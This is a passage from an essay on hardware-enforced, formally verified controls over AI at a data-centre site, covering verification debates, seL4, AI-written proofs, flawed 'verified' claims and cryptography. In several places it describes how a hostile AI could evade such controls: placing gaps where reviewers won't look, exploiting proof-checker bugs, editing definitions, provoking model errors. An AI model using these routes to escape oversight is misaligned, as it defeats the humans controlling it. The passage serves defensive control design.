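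Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), which Ammann quotes at length, argues that this approach cannot deliver strong guarantees about the physical world. Dickson argues that a proof applies to a simplified representation of the world, and the world can differ from it. His example is the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that its software was free of certain internal faults, but no guarantee that the landing would succeed or that a transistor would not fail. He also asks how anyone could know that a machine is the one the proof describes, with no backdoors or manufacturing defects.

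Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects that a world model has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because somebody must now show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or would not matter. He also says that even a small modern neural network, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for formal verification tools. This last objection does not affect the site claim, which needs no proof about the network.

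Omohundro replies that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, so they need not verify the world as they find it. Chip designers already do something similar by following design rules that give strong assurance of how the finished chip will behave. For AI, he proposes putting a gatekeeper between the complicated system and the outside world. The gatekeeper would work much like a provable contract, blocking any solution whose proof fails.

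Ammann adds that a model can be reliable without being exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the true figure is 12 or 49. Engineers call this a sound overapproximation, meaning that the model allows everything that can really happen, and perhaps some things that can't. For example, engineers can enforce the site's ten-minute limit without predicting exactly how each chip's clock behaves, as long as they know it runs at most 1% slow. If the chip lets authorisations expire after 9 minutes and 54 seconds by its own clock, none lasts more than ten real minutes.

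The same method works for people up to a point. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a range of human behaviour instead of predicting what each person will do. The model of the site could let one signer do anything with their key, including whatever an attacker might want. The two-signature rule must then hold even if the attacker fully controls that signer, so the engineers need no theory of how people are persuaded. However, the rule fails if the attacker controls both signers.

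Replying to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds dismisses the idea that overapproximations will be both sound and useful for serious safety properties. He thinks advocates cite simple, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, and advanced AI to argue that it is important. He also calls it vaporware and asks for a demonstration. His scepticism is reasonable for anything as open as conversation, and Ammann herself does not consider the approach promising for chatbots. She recommends it for scientifically well-understood domains, such as the control of electricity grids. The clock example is sound and useful, but it is among the simplest examples possible.

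The approach does not require certainty either. Martinez Suñe makes this objection to Dickson's account, pointing out that a safety specification can itself include probabilities of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ten-minute steps, of which there are 52,560 in a year, and an ε of one in a million, this lower bound is about 95% over one year of the site's operation and 59% over ten. A hostile AI would look for situations in which the model is wrong, so ε has to cover the errors it can provoke as well as those that arise by chance.

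For this reason Ammann wants monitors that compare the running system with the model and switch to a simple backup when the two diverge. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitors but says they would be pointless if anyone had a guarantee. This claim is too strong, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor checks whether the model still applies.

Dickson is right that no proof reaches all the way to a physical chip. His question about the actual machine is the reason for claims 5 and 6, which people have to support with inspection as well as mathematics. Hatfield-Dodds is right that a model moves the problem, but this can help by leaving questions that are easier to check. Testing can't settle whether any sequence of messages could ever fool a chip, but an engineer can measure whether its clock runs more than 1% slow. The remaining questions are harder for factories and people.

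### Why "harm" is so difficult to specify

Replacing the site claim with a rule that AI systems must not harm anyone would require a definition of harm. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) counts more than 29 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the proposal for the European Union's AI Act, and observes that the word has proved difficult to define properly. Even with a definition, someone would have to decide how to weigh a severe but unlikely harm against a mild but likely one, and how to add up harms to different people.

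Formal definitions of harm conflict on basic cases. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) divides them into causal accounts, where a decision harms someone if it causes the harm, and counterfactual accounts, where it harms someone if they would otherwise have been better off. Suppose an AI cuts the power to a clinic one second before a storm would have brought down the line. The AI caused the blackout, so a causal account can count its decision as harm. The patients would have been no better off if the AI had left the power on, so on a counterfactual account the decision did not harm them.

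Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification of harm can ever be complete. A second paper, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025), puts the result as an inequality. Let O be the true answer to whether something is harmful, and S the answer that the specification gives. H(O) measures the uncertainty about O in bits, and I(O; S) measures how much of it the specification removes. If harm is defined outside the specification and is at all ambiguous, then

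I(O; S) < H(O),

however good the learning algorithm and however much data it has. For example, suppose that half of all cases are harmful, so that H(O) is 1 bit, and that the specification gives the right answer 90% of the time for harmful and harmless cases alike. It then removes only about 0.53 bits of the uncertainty.

The theorem depends heavily on its assumption. The two sides are equal exactly when the specification settles every case, so the strict inequality is equivalent to the claim that some cases always remain unsettled. This is plausible for harm, which people argued about long before anyone wrote specifications. It is not true of "authorised" at the example site, because the specification defines the word to mean that two particular keys have signed for a particular program within the last ten minutes. The specification does not settle whether the signers were wise to sign,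 and Young's argument applies to that question.

Young also proves that a simplified version of another task, in which an AI checks whether it has interpreted its own instructions consistently, is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. The site's checking software has an easier job. It checks signatures against a rule that engineers chose partly because it was easy to check, and it doesn't have to search for a consistent reading of ambiguous words.

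Young's remedy is close to the site claim. Young recommends adding physical limits on what a system *can* do to software rules about what it *should* do. Young's example is a circuit breaker, which trips when the current is too high, whatever commands the software has issued.

### Resisting attack and doing no harm

In much of this dispute, people confuse two tasks. One is to prove that a system resists attack. The engineers built the system and have its full description, but they do not know what the attacker will send. A proof can cover every possible input, as it did for the door lock.

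To prove that a program will never harm anything else, engineers need a description of everything it might affect. Suppose an authorised program sends routine requests to the controllers of water pumps around the country, and one old controller has a fault that makes it shut down when it receives two ordinary requests in the same second. To prove the program harmless, the engineers would need an accurate model of that controller, every other machine the program could reach, and the people who depend on those machines.

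People easily confuse the tasks, as they did in the argument over DNA synthesis machines. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro imagined an AI for biochemical design that would refuse to make anything not "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds replied that this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro now says that they never proposed an automatic judge of which DNA is safe. In his account, a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that no rogue AI could make the machine produce anything else. Hatfield-Dodds's reading was a natural one given the 2023 wording, but the later version is a much more realistic goal because it doesn't require a proof that any DNA is safe.

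The site claim makes the same division, with the two signers in place of the board. If they authorise a program that goes on to attack a hospital's network, the site claim still holds. Under the claim, either signer can stop the program's use of the site within ten minutes by refusing to renew its authorisation.

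## Proving the software

Engineers have more experience with claim 1, that the checking software is correct, than with any of the other six. They have been proving programs correct for decades, and in 2026 AI made the work far cheaper. They begin by making the part that has to be correct as small as possible.

### Isolating a small core

Suppose a management computer beside each rack of accelerators decides what they may run. It needs network drivers, a job scheduler, logging and a web page for the operators, which could easily add up to millions of lines of code. The code for the decision itself can be very small, because it only takes a fingerprint of the program (a short number computed from its code and weights), two signatures and the time, and returns yes or no. If the rest of the software can neither change that result nor start a program without a yes, an attacker who hijacks the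 scheduler can delay jobs but can't run one of its own.

The kernel, the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware, has to keep these pieces apart. The Linux kernel includes drivers, file systems and networking, and has tens of millions of lines of code. A microkernel leaves those jobs to ordinary programs and keeps only a few, such as passing messages and controlling which programs can use which memory. seL4, the microkernel that Klein and colleagues verified, controls access with capabilities, which are tokens that name an object and what the holder may do with it. Programs can use their capabilities but can't forge them, because the kernel stores them in memory that programs can't access. On the management computer, the network driver would hold a capability to send the checking program a message, but none to write to that program's memory or start an accelerator.

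### What the seL4 theorems establish

The main theorem about seL4 is functional correctness. The team wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do with every request, and proved that the C code never does anything else. They defined when a state of the code matches a state of the specification, and then proved this for every step the kernel can take:

*If code state c matches specification state a, and the code moves from c to c′, then the specification allows a step from a to some a′ that matches c′.*

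The kernel starts in a matching state, so it still matches after any number of requests in any order. The argument has the same form as the one for the door lock, but covers far more states. The proof also rules out whole families of flaws. For example, FFmpeg's slice counter made it write outside its allotted memory. seL4's specification doesn't allow such a write, so nobody could complete the proof for a kernel with a flaw like that.

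Code that follows its specification can still be insecure if the specification allows something dangerous. The team therefore proved two more theorems. The integrity theorem (2011) shows that a program can change only what its capabilities allow. If the management computer's capabilities are set up correctly, a hijacked network driver can't overwrite the checking program, whatever system calls it makes.

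The confidentiality theorem (2013) shows that a program can't learn secrets it has no right to read. Take two states of the machine, s and t, that differ only in a secret, and write s ≈ t if the attacker's program can't tell them apart. After the same step from each, it must still be unable to:

s ≈ t implies s′ ≈ t′.

Functional correctness doesn't guarantee confidentiality. The original specification let the scheduler pick any program that was ready to run. Code that picked according to the digits of a secret key would have met that specification, and another program could have worked out the key from the order in which programs ran. The team had to remove this freedom before they could prove confidentiality. The theorem also requires a fixed schedule and most device interrupts switched off, and it does not cover timing side channels.

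Proving functional correctness was slow. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the usual figures of 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. That is fewer than two lines of C per person per working day, although about nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The proof exposed 144 defects in the C code, where earlier testing had found 16.

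### Carrying the proof down to machine code

Processors run machine instructions, not C, so a faulty compiler could introduce errors into a program whose C code has been proved correct. One remedy is to verify the compiler, as Xavier Leroy and colleagues did for CompCert, a C compiler. Its proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang and colleagues fed random programs to several compilers, including CompCert. They found errors in all of them, but CompCert's were in parts that the proof did not cover.

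The other remedy is to use an ordinary compiler and then prove that the instructions it produced match the source code. The seL4 team did this for ARM processors in 2013, which removed the compiler from the trusted base. The recent AI projects described below skip the source code and prove properties of the machine instructions.

The engineers still have to list their remaining assumptions. Klein and colleagues' assumptions about seL4 still apply, except that the compiler no longer has to be trusted. The management computer also relies on the start-up code handing out the right capabilities and the clock being accurate to within 1%. Engineers can prove or test some of these assumptions separately, but somebody has to be responsible for each one.

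### Six weeks with a helicopter

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested this design against professional attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. One of the programme's vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers rebuilt the helicopter's mission computer on seL4 and moved the less critical software, including a Linux system for the camera, into separate compartments.

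In 2015 DARPA gave a team of attackers six weeks to take over the helicopter. They started with full administrator access to one compartment, so they could run or crash anything inside it, but they failed to reach the flight controls from there. In an earlier test on a HACMS quadcopter, the attackers had six weeks and all the source code, and found no flaw they could use.

This result is stronger than that of an ordinary penetration test because the attackers started with control of part of the system. Engineers had not verified all of the helicopter's software, so the result also supports proving a small core and containing the rest. But the attackers were people with six weeks, and Schneier's law applies to them too. Against a much more capable AI, the helicopter's security depends on the proof and its assumptions. The test adds little beyond a check that nobody made an obvious mistake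 in putting the parts together.

### How AI changed the cost

Two years ago, few organisations could have afforded to formally verify their own software as the seL4 team did. AI first took over the more routine steps. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer at the verification company Galois found that Anthropic's Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps alone but needed a human "project manager" to guide the overall proof.

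Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, had a similar experience with cryptographic code. In February 2026 an AI prover called Aleph proved two theorems about the limits on a function's output. It broke each into small reusable lemmas and found that the first theorem didn't need one of its assumptions. People still had to write the specifications and find the loop invariants, which are statements that remain true each time a program goes round a loop, like the statement about badges in the lock proof. Two theorems are a small sample, and Klaus and colleagues expected AI to take over more of the work.

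It did so within months. The start-up Theorem had already used AI to translate all 1,276 statements in a verification textbook from one proof language, Rocq, to another, Lean. By its account, this took about two person-days of human effort, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. In autumn 2026, three groups published proofs about real compiled programs. The proofs appear in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a collaboration with Theorem; Google's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), by Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues; and Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026).

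| Project | Code | Processor in the model | Property proved | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 entry points in 123 libraries | RISC-V | The program exits without crashing | Rocq |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Signal's protocol library | 64-bit ARM | Secrecy and authentication of messages | Lean |
| Leip | A complete small program | 64-bit x86 | A run that reaches the main program ends as specified | Lean |

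Anthropic and Theorem started from existing tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which runs fuzzers on open-source libraries through small programs, each of which is an entry point. Fuzzing checks only some inputs, and the number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. The researchers proved a theorem that covers all of them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the compiled program exits normally on any such input, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion.

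Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks, and Rocq's checker accepted them. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that they came to about a billion lines. A person reading one line a second without sleep would need 32 years to finish, but the checker makes that unnecessary. While writing the proofs, Claude also found and patched bugs that had gone undetected for years. It could not complete proofs for some entry points, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those so that others can try.

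These theorems cover a model of a single-threaded program on Linux with a fixed amount of memory and a RISC-V processor, but most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a different version of the standard C library. The theorems also cover only the code that each entry point exercises. Most importantly, a program that never crashes can still give the wrong answer. The site's checking program could pass this kind of verification even if it accepted every signature it received.

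AlphaProof Code comes closer to what the site needs. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved security properties of the protocol library for Signal, an encrypted messaging service, in the form of unmodified machine code. These properties include authentication, which concerns whether a message comes from the person it appears to come from, and forward secrecy, which means that somebody who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. A human-guided agent wrote the specifications, and a team of autonomous agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. The result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, which is a lot to review carefully, but a team of people could do it.

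Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 worked on a small program for x86, the processor family that many data centres use. Even a small program is complicated on x86, because the standard C library, glibc, chooses fast routines to suit the processor. Its routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The equivalent routine in musl, the simpler library that Anthropic and Theorem used, has 14 instructions and four jumps. Leip writes that the project began in mid-September, so this result took about six weeks.

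Zellic's theorem depends on several conditions, including that the processor matches the one in the developers' test machine and that nothing outside interferes with the process. It also allows the program to crash or get stuck before its main part begins. The site could accept such a failure in a checking program whose approval is required before anything can run, because a crash would leave the accelerators idle.

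None of the three groups verified a whole operating system or data centre. But the checking program is much smaller than Signal's library or the 123 open-source libraries, so the length of the proof is probably no longer the main obstacle to claim 1. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) says the bottleneck is now the specification, the model and the choice of assumptions.

### How to judge a claim of "verified"

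Companies use "formally verified" to describe very different achievements. The site's operator could ask anyone offering verified software six questions, each drawn from a case where the answer was bad.

Software can be listed as fully verified even though no checker has accepted every part of its proof. In February 2026 the consultancy Symbolic Software reported vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that promotes its verified code. Cryspen replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code, and attributed two of the flaws to a fallback routine and an unverified wrapper around verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* then reported three more errors. One is a lemma stating that certain numbers fit in a single binary digit, when they range from 0 to 4,095. Cryspen's documentation listed the module as fully verified, but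 its build system skipped slow proofs by default, so no automated run had ever checked the lemma.

*Is the specification right?* The other two errors were in Cryspen's specification of ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys. One step expands a compressed number and should turn 0 into 0. With four-digit binary numbers, the specification turned 0 into 104 because somebody had copied a rounding constant from the function above. Symbolic Software acknowledges that the actual program did this step correctly. None of the three errors made the running code misbehave, so Cryspen was right in a narrow sense. But a proof can't show that correct code meets an incorrect specification. The code and the specification had disagreed since August 2024 without anyone noticing, which means nobody had completed the proof connecting them.

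*Can all the theorem's conditions be true at once?* In October 2025 the company Succinct announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had verified 62 instructions of SP1 Hypercube, a system that runs programs and produces cryptographic evidence that it ran them correctly. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, found complete and correct proofs for 51. Because of a copying error, one of the other theorems applied only when a certain number was both 0 and 1. That is impossible, so the theorem was true but did not show that the instruction was correct. Of the remaining ten instructions, three had no theorem and six had proofs with unfinished steps. Four of those six also had the wrong specification, so finishing their proofs would not have shown that the instructions were correct.

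*Do the conditions exclude inputs that an attacker could send?* The last of the eleven was a jump instruction. The RISC-V standard requires the processor to set the final binary digit of the destination address to zero, and SP1 left this step out. The theorem applied only to destinations for which the omission made no difference, so the proof missed the bug, but a standard test suite found it. The bug made SP1 crash on some valid programs, so an attacker might have used it to interrupt the service but not to fake a result.

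A proof about software can rely on parts that are not themselves verified. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified distributed systems that keep data consistent across several computers. It found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None were in the verified protocols. Most were in the thin layer of ordinary code that connected the verified part to the network and the disk, and the others were in the specifications and the verification tools. At the site, the code that passes a network message to the checking program therefore needs as much attention as the program itself.

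*The version with the proof may not be the version that runs.* SP1's proofs did not record which version of SP1 they described. Succinct fixed the jump instruction in a later release, and as of Gunton's article in May 2026, he and his colleagues had not tried to update the proofs. A similar problem arises when people prove facts about a copy of a program. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents rewrite 4,071 functions of the standard Python interpreter in Lean and tested each copy on tens of thousands of inputs. The project has produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. The method works very well for finding bugs, but it gives a weaker guarantee about Python than a proof about the machine code would, because testing is the only evidence that the copy matches the original.

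### Trusting the proof but not the specification

The AI that writes the proofs at the site may be the attacker, or the attacker may have tampered with it. A proof that the checker accepts can still be trusted as long as the checker is sound, meaning it never accepts a proof of a false statement. The same was true when an untrusted AI redesigned the door lock's controller.

In *Prediction* (2025), Kleppmann says he thinks it virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past a small, verified checker, but real checkers have had flaws. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau et al., 2020) reported that about one critical bug had been found each year in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq. One, fixed in 2015, involved types with more than 256 possible values. A fast evaluator inside the checker confused some of these values with one another, much as the faulty door lock confused 256 turns of the handle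 with none. A user could exploit this to prove that two different things were equal, then use that contradiction to prove anything.

Such bugs rarely harm mathematicians, who aren't trying to prove falsehoods, but an untrusted AI might be. AI models have already found flaws in widely used software that people had missed for decades. The operator should therefore treat a proof as hostile input. The checker should run on a machine with no other duties and no network connection, so that the AI gains little if a proof file crashes or hijacks the checker. The result then has to reach the site by a route the file can't influence.

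It also helps to use several checkers written by different people. In a presentation, Lean (2026) notes that disagreement between independent kernels (here, the cores of proof checkers) exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. A false proof would have to exploit a flaw in each of them. Abrahamsson and colleagues went further and verified a proof checker, *Candle* (2022), down to its machine code using a different proof assistant. That second assistant must still be trusted, but a hostile AI that only submits proofs to Candle cannot attack the second assistant directly.

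Nothing similar protects the specification. Suppose an AI wrote the rule for the checking program as "a program runs only if two valid signatures are on file". This rule doesn't require the signatures to be for that program. An attacker could run an unapproved program by reusing the signatures from an approved one, and every proof checker would still accept the proof.

AI models can write good specifications. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* tested Claude Code on CLEVER, a set of small programming problems, and judged its specifications arguably valid for 98.8% of them. A stricter test compared its specifications with reference specifications, and 81.3% passed on the part of the benchmark where the references were correct. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, but deciding whether a specification was right was difficult even for small problems with reference answers.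 The model was also trying to help, whereas an AI that wanted a gap in the specification would put it where reviewers were least likely to look.

AI can still help people review a specification. After the test suite exposed the bug in SP1's jump instruction, Gunton's colleague Alex Hicks gave it to an AI agent as an example and had the agent list every theorem with its assumptions. The agent found the impossible condition and the wrong specifications, which Gunton says a manual review of the assumptions alone would have missed. This use needs less trust because people can confirm each error the agent reports, though they can't conclude that there are no errors if it reports none.

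People also need to control the text that the checker reads. Gunton points out that Lean translates what a person writes into a simpler internal language before checking it, and a mistake in the translation could make the checker accept a valid proof of a different statement. An AI that can edit the definitions could cause the same problem on purpose, for example by changing what "valid" means in a file that nobody rereads. In AlphaProof Code, the agents' proofs count only if Lean's checker accepts them against an already approved specification.

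The site's operator can do the same, and has an advantage over Google's team because the rule is short. It needs definitions of a program's fingerprint, a signature, the two parties' keys and the age of an authorisation, which two people could write independently and then compare line by line. Processor models are longer, but many other projects use and test the same ones. The definition of a valid signature is also short, since it specifies only a calculation that the software must carry out. A proof about the software does not establish whether an attacker without the key could produce a signature that passes the calculation, which is a separate mathematical question.

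## Choosing cryptography that survives better mathematics

Claim 2 is that nobody can forge an authorisation. The two parties would normally approve a program with digital signatures. Each party signs with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which the checking software can use to test signatures but not to make them. Cryptographers call many such schemes "provably secure", but the proofs assume that some mathematical problem is hard to solve.

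### Proofs that assume a hard problem

One of the simplest examples is the signature scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979. The signer picks two large primes, keeps them secret and publishes their product, N. To sign a message with fingerprint h, the signer finds a number s whose square leaves the remainder h when divided by N. Anyone can check the signature by squaring s. Finding s is easy for someone who knows the two primes, and Rabin proved that anyone else who could find it could also work out the primes.

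Suppose N is 77 and a forger has a machine that finds these square roots. The forger picks a random number, say 10, squares it to get 100, and gives the machine the remainder after dividing by 77, which is 23. The square roots of 23 are 10, 32, 45 and 67, and the machine's answer can't depend on which one the forger picked, because it receives only 23. If it returns 45, the forger subtracts 10 to get 35. The largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, one of the secret primes. The answer 32 reveals the other prime, 11, in the same way, while 10 and 67 reveal nothing. Each attempt therefore works half the time, so a few repetitions will almost certainly reveal the primes.

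Cryptographers call this kind of argument a reduction. It has the form:

*If attacker A can forge signatures in time T, then a program that uses A can solve the hard problem in little more than time T.*

The security of the signatures is conditional on factoring being hard. If factoring N takes a billion years, forging a signature takes almost as long. But if somebody finds a fast way to factor, the signatures are worthless, even though the theorem is still true. Shor's algorithm is already such a method for anyone with a large enough quantum computer, and a superhuman mathematician could find another.

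### P versus NP and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The most damaging discovery would be a fast method for solving every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The P versus NP question is whether such a method exists, and P = NP means that it does. Forging a signature is a problem of this kind, because anyone with the public key can quickly check a guess. A practical method would therefore break every public-key signature scheme.

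Whether P ≠ NP is still an open question. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow says he believes that P ≠ NP but sees no good approach to a proof. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Researchers have seen it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

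Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that the site's signatures are secure. It would show that some cases of some problems are hard, whereas a signature scheme needs nearly every key it generates to be hard to break. If P = NP, the algorithm for solving NP problems might still be too slow to use, as Fortnow points out.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of n true-or-false values satisfies a formula of a certain type. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted this with an algorithm whose running time is roughly

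2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to make ETH false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed ETH, and that these results may still be true even though the assumption behind them is false.

The algorithm gives no help against any deployed cipher. An attacker can write the search for a cipher's key as a formula of this type, but Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, and the observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. Proofs about deployed signatures also do not usually assume ETH.

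The result matters more as evidence about how reliable expert confidence is. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow discussed several conjectures, including a strong form of ETH, and wrote that computer scientists "will not likely disprove these assumptions in the near future". His prediction held for ten years, but a data centre designed on that advice could still be running.

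### What AI cryptanalysis found in 2026

AI models have also attacked particular schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the first three results in the table, all by Claude Mythos Preview. Ciphers such as AES and LEA scramble data in repeated rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's security margin.

| Target | Result | Why deployed systems are safe from it |
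|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 signatures | The cost of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ | HAWK was only a candidate standard |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | An attack 200 to 800 times faster than before | It needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages and does not reach the full cipher |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | A key in under an hour on a desktop computer | The full cipher has 11 more rounds |
| Structured lattices | A much faster quantum method for very large keys | At the sizes in use, it costs more than older attacks |

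HAWK had survived two years of expert review before the model found the weakness in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green finds it particularly worrying that the attack needed no new mathematics. The model had applied known tools more thoroughly than people had. The Hacker News (2026) reports that on CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks, five models broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes and six to 12 full-strength ones.

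The lattice result, published on 30 November, concerns schemes that organisations are adopting now. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Two US standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on certain problems about highly structured lattices being hard even for quantum computers. Unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows roughly like n^(log n) instead of 2ⁿ. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed, calls the computation needed for the attack at real key sizes "galactic". Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers.

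The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is more worried about the choice of standard. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), he recalls asking people in 2022, when the US standards body settled on structured lattices, why they would not accept larger keys in exchange for less structure, and never getting an answer that fully made sense to him. In an update that Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, Aaronson adds that the computation the attack needs still grows exponentially with the lattice's rank, one of the scheme's size settings. The danger to real schemes may depend on whether anyone can reduce that growth. Days earlier, in *Every call* (2026), he had written that it would be "astonishing" luck if every current protocol survived AI mathematicians unscathed, though he knew of no specific break that put deployed systems in immediate danger.

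Ordinary ciphers look sturdier than public-key schemes. Green explains that their designers deliberately make them messy and hard to untangle. Public-key schemes need a neat mathematical structure with a hidden shortcut for the key's owner, and people have found only a handful. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* suggests that AI has a real chance of proving every relevant scheme breakable, although that is much harder than breaking one.

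Signatures don't need such a structure. In a hash-based scheme, the signer might publish the fingerprints of two secret numbers, then reveal the first number to sign "yes" or the second to sign "no". A forger would have to work backwards from a fingerprint to a number that produces it. If the site uses signatures, a hash-based scheme is a cautious choice. CIRG also recommends hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. Each party at the site should sign with both schemes. If one party used only lattices and the other only hashes, an attacker who broke the lattice scheme could forge the first party's signature and would then need to deceive only the second party.

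### Security that does not depend on computing power

Some cryptography is unconditionally secure, meaning that its security doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve. The oldest example is the one-time pad, which encrypts a binary message using a random key of the same length that is never reused. Each 1 in the key flips the corresponding digit of the message, and each 0 leaves it unchanged. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that the encrypted message reveals nothing about the original except its length. Exactly one key would produce the encrypted text from each possible message, and all keys are equally likely. An attacker who tries every key therefore gets a list of every possible message of that length.

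A one-time pad doesn't prevent forgery. An attacker who knows that a certain digit means "stop" when it is 0 and "run" when it is 1 can reverse the command by flipping the encrypted digit. The site needs a message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with the secret key can compute. The slides *Modeling the security of cryptography* list a 1974 code by Gilbert, MacWilliams and Sloane alongside the one-time pad as a scheme that no attacker can break, except by a lucky guess whose probability the user chooses.

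Secret sharing protects a stored key in a similar way. In Adi Shamir's 1979 method, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each guardian receives one point on the line. Any two guardians can combine their points to find the line and the secret, but one point alone reveals nothing because a line through it can cross the axis at any height. The inspector could divide a backup key among three safes this way, so that the contents of any two are enough to recover it.

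### A one-time tag for the example site

Suppose the inspector wants to send the site an authorisation m, written as 128 binary digits. The inspector and the checking software share two random secrets, a and b, of the same length. The inspector sends m with the tag

t = a·m + b.

The arithmetic takes place in a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, a finite set of numbers that can be added, subtracted, multiplied and divided (except by zero). The software computes the tag itself and accepts the message only if the two tags match. Both sides then erase a and b.

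An attacker who intercepts m and t has one equation with two unknowns. For every possible a, there is exactly one b that fits, so all 2¹²⁸ values of a remain equally likely. Suppose the attacker sends a different message m′ with a tag t′. The software will accept it only if t′ = a·m′ + b. Subtracting the first equation gives

a = (t′ − t) / (m′ − m).

Only one value of a satisfies this, so the forgery succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, the same as guessing a 128-bit key in one try. The probability is the same if the attacker hasn't yet seen a message, because every value of b is equally likely. More computing power doesn't help, because nothing the attacker has seen makes one value of a more likely than another.

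The scheme can be worked by hand using the whole numbers from 0 to 6 and keeping only the remainder after division by 7. If a = 3 and b = 5, the message 2 has the tag 4. An attacker who knows only this message and its tag, and wants the tag for the message 3, can try all seven values of a, which give the tags 4, 5, 6, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each possible tag appears once, so a guess has one chance in seven of being right.

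A program with its weights is much longer than 128 digits. Shortening it with an ordinary fingerprint would bring back a conjecture, because a better mathematician might find a second program with the same fingerprint. The inspector can instead divide the program into L blocks and use

t = b + a·m₁ + a²·m₂ + … + aᴸ·m_L.

If the length is fixed, a forgery works only when the value a solves an equation of degree at most L. Such an equation has at most L solutions, so the chance of a successful forgery is at most L/2¹²⁸, or about 2⁻⁹² for a one-terabyte program. The site needs to do this long calculation only when it loads a program, and renewals can refer to the loaded copy by a short number.

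### Making, delivering and guarding keys

Each short message uses up 32 bytes of key, 16 for a and 16 for b. At one message a second, that comes to 1.01 gigabytes a year. If each of the 10,000 accelerators needs its own renewal every ten minutes, the site receives about 17 messages a second from each party and uses about 17 gigabytes of key a year per party, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

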